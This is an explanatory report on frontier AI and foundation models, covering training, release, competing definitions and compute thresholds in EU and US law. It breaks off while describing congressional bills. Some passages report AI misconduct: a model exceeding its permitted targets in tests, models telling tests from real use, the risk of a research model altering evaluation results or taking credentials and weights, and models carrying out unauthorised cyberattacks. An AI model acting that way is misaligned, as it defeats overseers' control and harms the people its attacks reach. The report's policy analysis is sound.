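# Frontier AI and Foundation Models as a Public-Safety Concern: What the Terms Cover and What Safety Measures Are Proposed

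## How large AI models are trained, released and adapted

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 governments have treated these models as a possible danger to public safety. They are all foundation models, which *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defines as models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses "frontier" only for highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping to design biochemical weapons or by evading human control. It argues that rules would have to apply while a company develops a model, when it releases it, and afterwards.

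This section uses GPT-6.2, which the American company OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, as its main example of how a model is trained, released and adapted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes one version, Astra, as the company's model for the hardest projects and the other, Sol, as an efficient model for everyday work. Where there is little public detail on GPT-6.2, the section uses earlier models instead.

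### Pre-training

Developers begin by collecting data, mostly from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out some harmful content and put the rest into a standard format. Some of this filtering is done for safety, since curation can remove examples containing dangerous knowledge (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), OpenAI says it trains its models on publicly available internet data, data obtained through partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

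The first and largest stage of training is pre-training. For a language model, software splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model's task is to predict the next token. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The predictions are useless at first. For each passage, the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. Because the correct answers are already in the text, nobody has to label it by hand, and developers can use enormous amounts of it.

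After training on billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode a great deal about grammar, chemistry, programming and whatever else the data contained. Engineers don't program this knowledge in, and the model's abilities can surprise the people who built it. Bommasani and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Users could get GPT-3 to do a new task by describing it in ordinary language, an ability that OpenAI had not specifically trained it to have and that researchers had not expected. Much of the worry about dangerous capabilities comes from this unpredictability, since a developer has to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

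The weights are also the part of a model that a developer has to guard, because they are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

### Training compute, and the cost of running a model

Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The term "compute" causes some confusion because engineers also use it for the chips and for their speed in operations per second.

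Training compute, the total amount of computation used to train a model, rises with the number of weights and the amount of data. According to Bengio and colleagues, most advances in capability over the past decade came from larger training runs. Lawmakers have therefore used training compute as a rough early sign of how capable a model might be.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, including data and specialised labour. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less per use. To produce one token, the computer passes the text so far through the network. Training does this for all the training data, and each time it also calculates how to change the weights, which takes more arithmetic than the prediction.

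Prices show roughly how large the gap is. Infobae, in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words, costs the customer about four cents. At the same rate, $100 million would buy 2.5 trillion output tokens. OpenAI may charge more or less than it spends, but no plausible margin would account for a gap of that size.

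Total running costs can still be very large, because at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. "Reasoning" systems have also raised the cost of each answer, because they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they reply. Someone who steals the weights or downloads them legally still gets the product of a very expensive training run and pays only to run the model.

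### Post-training

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text well but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into a product. One method is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as exemplary answers to questions or, for a medical use, a large collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so training needs much less human labour. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

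At this stage, a developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, though the knowledge needed to answer them may remain in the weights.

Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 capability gains have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. One cheap form of post-training, called distillation, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune its V3 model, reportedly for about $10,000. Some improvements are therefore very cheap once a good base model exists, but this figure excludes V3's pre-training and so doesn't reflect the full cost of making a leading model.

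One base model can also yield several models. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026), the GPT-6.2 that ChatGPT users have had for ordinary chat since 23 November is a version of Sol that OpenAI optimised for everyday conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, it followed complex instructions 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the earlier GPT-6. Because the comparison is with an older model, it does not show how much of the gain came from the conversational tuning.

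### Testing and internal use

Developers test models during and after training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular thing that matters for a decision, such as whether to release it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several such tests. In one, the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify what went wrong. OpenAI uses the result to judge how much the model could help build better AI.

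Some evaluations test conduct instead. OpenAI built one to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the targets it had permission to touch. Without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Bengio and colleagues warn that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. They also warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

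Employees usually work with a model before the public does. With GPT-6.2, this internal use raised safety concerns because Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. Infobae reports that before OpenAI expanded Astra's internal use in Codex, its programming tool, it evaluated the model's behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says a model doing research could alter evaluation code or results and might have opportunities to obtain login credentials or model weights. A rule that applied only on the day of public release would not cover these risks during internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document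 released with the models, has a section on internal deployment as well as sections on training data, capability tests and safeguards.

### From model to AI system

A model on its own takes in data and produces data. People use it as part of an AI system, which also includes the software, tools and permissions through which the model acts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. A system may also include filters that block harmful requests or answers.

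Changing these surrounding parts can affect what a user can do, even if the weights stay the same. Anthropic, another American developer, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to approved customers.

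An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. The model produces an instruction, such as to open a file or click a button, and the software around it, often called scaffolding, carries out the instruction and returns the result. The model then produces the next instruction, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. According to InfoQ (2026), GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records, install and test software, and fix problems visible on a screen. OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The permissions that make an agent useful also allow its mistakes to have direct effects, since no person has to act on the model's output first.

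### Release

Most leading developers use closed-weight release, which means they keep the weights on computers they control. They give access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can monitor use, block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can also limit access to certain customers. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, to approved users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

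In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own machines, study it closely and keep their data private. The developer cannot see what they do with it or recall the copies. People often call such releases "open source", but the term "open-weight" avoids a dispute over what that means. Anderljung and colleagues use "open source" for any model that is freely available online, even under a licence that restricts its use, whereas many computer scientists would not call a model with such a licence open source.

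### Changes after release

Developers continue to update a model after release by fine-tuning it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts, which saves them from repeating pre-training. Customers also build on it, and a shop's customer service chatbot may well run on another company's model. The simplest way to adapt a model is to give it written instructions, which doesn't change its weights. Adding tools or agent software doesn't change them either, but it can greatly extend what the model does.

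Outsiders can change a model more deeply by fine-tuning it, and they have the most freedom to do so when its weights are open. The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* page reports that the company Cognition made its programming model SWE-2.1 by applying reinforcement learning to an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. The same access would let someone train a model to stop refusing requests. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that every model adapted from a foundation model also inherits the original's flaws. Even when the weights are closed, an outsider can partly copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a process called distillation. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2.

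### The leading developers at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the most capable models, and all three released new flagships between 9 and 18 November 2026. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Other developers include Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot AI, and Baidu and Moonshot AI have published weights. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the OSWorld 2.1 benchmark. In OpenAI's own tests on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of an attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but no model broke into a fully protected target.

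*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, 2026) reports that frontier models now solve complex problems independently and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and that members of the US Congress are preparing bills in response. Any such law must define which models it covers, and the terms in use differ on this. Further questions are why governments worry about these models in particular, how good the evidence is for each harm they fear, what developers and governments should do about those harms and at which stage of a model's life, and who should check that they have done it.

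## What "foundation model", "general-purpose AI" and "frontier AI" mean

The three terms cover different sets of models. "Foundation model" describes how developers build and reuse a model, "general-purpose AI model" describes the range of tasks it can do, and "frontier AI" refers to the most capable or most dangerous general-purpose models. The first two terms each have one standard definition, but "frontier AI" has several. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) still found no agreed definition in November 2026.

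### Foundation model

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. Its definition requires only broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. It has no criteria for size, quality or danger. Bommasani and colleagues' examples were GPT-3, BERT (a language model that Google's search engine already used) and CLIP, which works with both images and text.

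The Stanford researchers acknowledged that neural networks and self-supervised learning, which needs no human labelling, had existed for decades. But before 2019, they wrote, self-supervised training of language models was one specialty within language research, and afterwards most of the field built on it.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" because existing names did not fit. "Pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" described only the technique. "Language model" was too narrow, because researchers were already applying the same methods to images, speech and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" conveyed the range of tasks but not that the model is unfinished. The paper uses "foundation" because the model is incomplete by itself and people build many others on top of it.

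Bommasani and colleagues summed up the importance of these models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training rather than explicit design. In the machine learning of the 1990s, systems learned how to do a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. With deep learning, from about 2010, they also learned which features to use to recognise things, such as patterns in an image. With foundation models, whole abilities emerged, such as GPT-3's unplanned ability to take on a new task from a written description.

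Homogenization means that more and more applications rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same models. Researchers first used the same learning algorithm for many purposes, and later the same neural network design. By 2021 almost all leading language-processing models were adaptations of a few foundation models, such as BERT and T5. An improvement to one of these could quickly benefit the whole field, but a flaw could spread just as widely. Bommasani and colleagues worried that many products would depend on a few models whose abilities and defects nobody fully understood.

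### General-purpose AI model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition applies however the company puts the model on the market, so it covers open-weight models as well as those offered through an API. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they market them.

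The EU definition of a general-purpose AI model also requires competence. A weak model trained on broad data could still be a foundation model if people could adapt it to many tasks, but it would be a general-purpose AI model only if it could do many tasks competently. In practice, the two terms cover mostly the same models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The Act also has a narrower class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which is the nearest thing in EU law to frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their proposals with the EU's. The confusion still occurs. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, describes the Act's duties to publish copyright policies and training-data summaries as duties on "frontier AI developers", but they apply to developers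 of general-purpose models more broadly.

### Six definitions of frontier AI

A modest language model can meet both definitions above, so neither term singles out the strongest models. "Frontier AI" does, but people who use the term disagree about which models it covers.

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI by its potential to cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale, whether through misuse or accident. They admit that it is unclear how dangerous a capability has to be to count.

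Most later definitions compare a model with the best ones available. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) did so before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit agreed on a broader version in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit used a third version, which appears in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

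Two other definitions allow a margin of a year. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading developers, uses one in *Our mission* to decide which companies can join. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the other to identify the developers that independent auditors should examine.

| Source | What counts as frontier AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety | Danger |
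| UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | Highly capable general-purpose models with a wide range of uses that are at least as capable as today's most advanced models | Comparison with the best |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The same general-purpose models, plus specific narrow AI that could cause harm and whose capabilities match or exceed those of today's most advanced models | Comparison with the best, plus danger for narrow AI |
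| Seoul commitments, 2024 (ETO AGORA) | Highly capable general-purpose models or systems with a wide range of uses that are at least as capable as the most advanced models | Comparison with the best |
| Frontier Model Forum | General-purpose models that outperform all other models in wide deployment for at least 12 months | Comparison with the best, with a margin |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | General-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art | Comparison with the best, with a margin |

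Small differences in wording can change which models a definition covers. The UK government evidently expected the standard for frontier AI to rise. Its *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* describes what the definition mainly covered "as of October 2023" and predicts that open-source models will improve but stay behind the frontier. However, "today's most advanced models" in the UK discussion paper could also mean the best models of October 2023. GPT-4 would then set a permanent standard that many later models would meet. The Seoul version makes the moving standard clearer by dropping the word "today's".

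Under the Forum's rule, a frontier model must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a leading model keeps its status until a better one has been in wide use for a year. Brundage and colleagues set nearly the same standard, because a model one year behind performs about as well as the best model did a year ago.

Brundage and colleagues see the main difference between their definition and the Forum's as being that theirs covers systems as well as models. The Forum also accepts either ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities as evidence, whereas Brundage and colleagues use a broad set of general benchmarks. A general-purpose model with middling overall scores but an exceptional ability to attack computer networks could therefore meet the Forum's definition but not theirs.

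### What follows from each kind of definition

Toner and Fist, policy researchers at two Washington think tanks, distinguished definitions of frontier AI based on the cutting edge from those based on a level of risk, following workshops in the summer of 2023. They also distinguished a "thin" frontier, which contains only models with unprecedented capabilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes some models slightly behind those. The UK and Seoul definitions describe a fairly thin frontier. The Forum chose a thicker one to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

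If "frontier" is defined by comparison with the most capable models, a model stops being frontier as better ones appear, even though it hasn't changed. This definition keeps attention on the newest models, which people understand least, and keeps the number of covered models fairly small. But a model that could help someone make a weapon is just as able to do so after better models appear.

If "frontier" is defined by danger, an old model stays covered for as long as it could cause severe harm. The list of covered models is then likely to grow every year and eventually include models far behind the best. Someone also has to judge which models are dangerous. Toner and Fist accept that such a definition fits the reason for regulating, but think it departs from the ordinary meaning of "frontier".

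They consider the definition based on the cutting edge more feasible for regulation. Their main aim was to help governments track the progress of general-purpose models, which is a reason to watch the newest ones. The case for this definition is weaker when a rule limits who may have a dangerous model, because the limit is still needed after a better model comes out.

If a definition based on danger covered only models with proven dangerous capabilities, rules that used it would apply too late to require the tests that could prove them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore include models that "could" have such capabilities. To identify these models, they suggest looking first at those that advance the state of the art, and they advise regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify.

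At first, the definition based on danger would cover nearly the same models as one based on the cutting edge. Later, as researchers learned which capabilities were dangerous and what kind of training produced them, the danger-based definition could extend to new models much less capable than the best. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their wording isn't precise enough for a regulation.

Participants in the workshops suggested that a threshold for training compute could be supplemented with benchmark scores, the money or energy used in development, and how widely people use the model. Toner and Fist describe two ways to combine such criteria. A regulator could start with a narrow definition and use other criteria to add models, or it could cover many companies and let them show that they should be exempt. They compare the second approach to the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which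 exposes many companies to possible liability but protects those that behave responsibly, for example by removing copyrighted material when its owner complains.

Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability because it relates more directly to risk than spending or computing power does. They acknowledge that these cruder measures are easier to administer and let companies predict whether a rule will apply to them. They also point out a weakness in their one-year margin. If progress slows, last year's best score will be close to this year's and very few systems may qualify, while faster progress could bring in many more.

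### Hard cases

The table below applies each definition to six cases that are hard to classify. The unreleased model is assumed to be its company's best and at least as good as the best public models. "If dangerous" includes models that could turn out to be dangerous.

| Definition | GPT-4 today | Narrow biological design model | Small distilled model | Unreleased model used inside its company | Ordinary model with powerful agent software | Open-weight model a few months behind |
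|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model (Bommasani and colleagues) | Yes | Depends on its breadth | If adaptable to many tasks | Yes | Yes, the model alone | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model (EU AI Act) | Yes | No | If general and competent | Not if only for research or prototyping before marketing | Yes, the model alone | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Probably not | No | If dangerous | If dangerous | Unclear | If dangerous |
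| UK government, discussion paper | No | No | If it matches the best | Yes | No | If it matches the best |
| UK government, Bletchley Declaration | No | If harmful and advanced enough | If it matches the best | Yes | No | If it matches the best |
| Seoul commitments (ETO AGORA) | No | No | If it matches the best | Yes | If the system matches the best | If it matches the best |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | If it beats the year-old models | Yes | No | Probably |
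| Brundage and colleagues | No | No | If within a year | Yes | If the system is within a year | Yes, but outside their audit plan |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when it was among the best models in the world. It is still a foundation model and a general-purpose AI model, but newer models have overtaken it. Sexton's May 2026 list of seven frontier models includes GPT-5.5 but not GPT-4.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the foundation models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. GPT-4 was one of those models, so under their danger-based definition it may never have been frontier AI, even when it led the field. A later model that did meet the definition would still meet it however old it became.

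Some narrow models learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. These models may be dangerous even if they can't do general tasks such as writing an essay. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked a narrow drug-discovery system for highly toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

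"Frontier AI Regulation" leaves narrow models out of frontier AI, even dangerous ones. If someone builds a model to find toxic molecules, for example, the harm is intended or at least foreseeable, and more specific laws can deal with it. The paper includes foundation models that someone could fine-tune to create a severe danger in one field. The UK discussion paper also excluded narrow models from frontier AI, though the government put dangerous ones on the agenda of the AI Safety Summit.

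The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI includes narrow models that could cause harm. Read strictly, it also requires these models to match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The declaration doesn't explain how to compare a protein model with a chatbot, so the sensible reading is that only their capabilities in the dangerous field should be compared.

Brundage and colleagues recognise that their general benchmarks would miss a dangerous but specialised model. They suggest that auditors could also test for particular risks, and that meeting the threshold on any one test would be enough to bring a system within scope. The Stanford definition could cover some biological models, since a broad model of proteins might serve as the base for many different tools.

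None of the definitions excludes a model for being small. Distillation can pass on a large model's reasoning abilities, as Ravindran and colleagues note, but the smaller model will often be less capable than the large one. In that case, it could fail to meet the UK and Seoul definitions but still fall within the one-year margin in the other two.

A student model's danger depends on which abilities its training passed on. A student that learned mainly mathematics might score well enough on benchmarks to count as frontier AI without gaining much dangerous knowledge. Another could have modest general scores but be very good at finding flaws in software. Ranking models by danger would make the second the greater concern, while ranking them by benchmark scores could easily put the first ahead.

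A company may use its strongest model for its own research months before releasing it, or may never release it. An unreleased model can still be a foundation model, and none of the frontier definitions requires release. The Forum's definition requires wide deployment only of the older models used for comparison. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use because harm can arise even if the public never gets access.

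The EU definition excludes models used for research and prototyping before they reach the market. The other definitions include these models, but people outside the company may not know that one exists, in which case they cannot tell how far it has advanced the state of the art.

Adding powerful agent software to an ordinary model leaves its weights unchanged, so the model would still count as ordinary under a definition that covers only models. The Seoul commitments and Brundage and colleagues include systems, so the combination could count as frontier AI under their definitions. Brundage and colleagues also treat a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends a frontier model's capabilities by adding tools.

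Sexton gives OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw as examples of agent systems that are not frontier models, and warns that rules for models alone will miss them. Anderljung and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to such systems. They cite researchers who gave an agent access to a remotely controlled laboratory and reported that the model was in some cases willing to outline workable ways to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons, and to act on them. If tools can bring out a dangerous ability, arguably the model "could" have had it all along. But read this way, the definition might cover almost any capable model, because nobody knows what software people will build around it.

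The Forum would probably count an open-weight model a few months behind the best as frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues would too, though their auditing plan focuses on closed-weight models. The UK and Seoul definitions would exclude it if they require a model to match the very best. Sexton takes a broader view and lists the open-weight DeepSeek V4 among the seven models at the frontier.

Within a year or two, such a model will no longer meet any definition based on the best current models, but people will still have copies of its weights. If it has a dangerous capability, only a definition based on danger will still cover it, and by then there may be little a regulator can do about the copies.

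### Objections to the words

One objection to "foundation" is that the word may make these models sound safer to build on than they are. People expect a foundation to be solid, but the models can fail in unexpected ways. Bommasani and colleagues intended the comparison with a building partly as a warning. They wrote that poorly constructed foundations were "a recipe for disaster" and that they could not tell whether these ones were trustworthy. Their own use of the word therefore wasn't an overclaim, but people who see it in an advertisement or a law may not know about the warning.

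Helfrich (2024), in *The Harms of Terminology*, criticizes "frontier" on more political grounds, objecting that it carries a colonial image and serves developers' interests. In colonial history, the frontier was the edge of the land that settlers intended to take, often from people who already lived there. The word can make AI companies look like explorers and their expansion look inevitable. Ravindran and colleagues report a related criticism, that "frontier AI" is hype about hypothetical dangers and distracts from the harm AI already does.

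The concern about developers' interests has some basis. The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. Toner and Fist, whose workshops had technical contributors from Microsoft and OpenAI, warned that powerful companies could capture the regulation. But the term also singles out these companies for extra duties. The governments at Bletchley said that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

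The claim that the dangers are hypothetical was stronger in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues agreed that existing models did not yet appear to pose the severe risks they had in mind. By May 2026, according to Sexton, Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models because of the models' capabilities in cyberattack and defence. This is evidence of a real capability in one field, but it doesn't settle whether the more extreme predictions are right.

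As for distraction, supporters of frontier rules say they want them alongside other measures. Toner and Fist say that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, and that frontier rules would do little to address them. Whether governments give those harms enough attention depends on their other policies.

Evidence about danger doesn't address the colonial image in the word "frontier". "The most capable general-purpose models" would avoid that image and mean much the same as "frontier AI" does in most of these definitions. But lawmakers who used that phrase would still have to decide how capable a model must be before a rule applies to it.

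## How laws decide which models and companies are covered

A company planning a new model needs to know before training begins whether a law will apply. "The most capable models" is too vague for that, so most legislators have set a threshold for training compute, and the law covers models that exceed it. Some laws add a second test for the company, usually based on its revenue.

### Why training compute came first

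A rule based directly on dangerous capabilities would often come too late, since developers may discover those capabilities only once a model is finished. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by then someone may already have stolen the weights or used the model to do serious harm. But a company has to decide how much computing power to use before it starts training a model, so a regulator can use that figure to ask for a risk assessment in advance.

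Compute thresholds also exempt most of the industry. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, each doing one or two a year, and thought the cost of complying would be small compared with the cost of training. His argument depends on models continuing to improve as developers use more compute and data. He accepts that it would be much weaker if this stopped, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed.

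In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives three criteria for choosing a threshold: how early the figure can be known, how easily people can agree on a way to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Outside checks matter because companies left to judge whether a law applies to them may decide that it doesn't. The report gives the example of an earlier New York rule on AI, which had little visible effect for this reason.

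Training compute does well on the first two criteria, since developers can estimate it before training using fairly well established methods. It does less well on the third, because a data centre operator may be able to check how much computing a customer did, but someone who has only the finished model can't. SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas California's and New York's current laws place duties only on developers. The companies best placed to check the figure therefore have no duty to do so under these laws.

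### Estimating a model's compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

**C = 6ND**

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per active weight, plus about four more operations per active weight to calculate how to adjust the weights. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some smaller calculations.

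Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 after training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many newer models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a developer trains a sparse model with 49 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula uses only the active parameters, so the model could have more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B and still need less than a quarter of the compute.

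If a company keeps N and D secret, researchers can instead estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity that the company used. These estimates are less certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The main legal thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in the United States. They apply to the three cases as follows.

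| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the American 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model (illustrative) | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (Epoch's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

Grok 4 would fall below the American threshold only if Epoch's estimate were five times too high. The sparse model is much closer to the EU's threshold. Another 4 or 5 trillion tokens of training data would put it over, as would a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, which the EU also counts.

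According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the EU's threshold covers models trained with about half the compute of a leading model from 2023. A fixed threshold doesn't match either type of definition described in the previous section. It still covers old models after better ones overtake them, and it applies without anyone having to show that a model is dangerous.

### The EU's tests

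The AI Act has one set of rules for all general-purpose AI models and a stricter set for those with systemic risk. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission gave training compute above 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A large model that only transcribes speech would not count. All three models in the table are well above 10²³ FLOP.

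A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. As Bommasani and colleagues explain in the California Report, it can consider the model's number of parameters, the size of its dataset, the cost and energy used in training, its results in capability tests, and its number of users. Having 10,000 registered business users is enough to show a wide reach. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to risky models that don't meet these numerical thresholds. The EU could therefore still apply its stricter rules to the sparse model if it turned out to be very good at attacking computer networks.

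The guidelines also say when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than most fine-tuning takes.

### American laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This was one way to cover the narrow biological models that most definitions of frontier AI leave out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

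California kept the higher figure in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to a California Department of Technology page, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the law applies during training, before anyone knows how capable the model will be.

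SB 53's definition of a frontier developer also leaves out many companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The result is a frontier model, because the original training counts towards the threshold. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so the start-up isn't one if its fine-tuning takes less than that. Nobody may be responsible under SB 53 for dangerous abilities that the fine-tuning adds, unless the original developer is.

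According to JD Supra, SB 53 places further duties on "large" frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts, so a developer can't fall below the threshold by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes both as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. The RAISE Act shares California's threshold of 10²⁶ and also reserves its revenue test for large developers (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

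### Bills in Congress

By late November 2026, several bills in Congress proposed different tests, but none had become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It adds two higher tiers based on a company's finances over the previous 36 months. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

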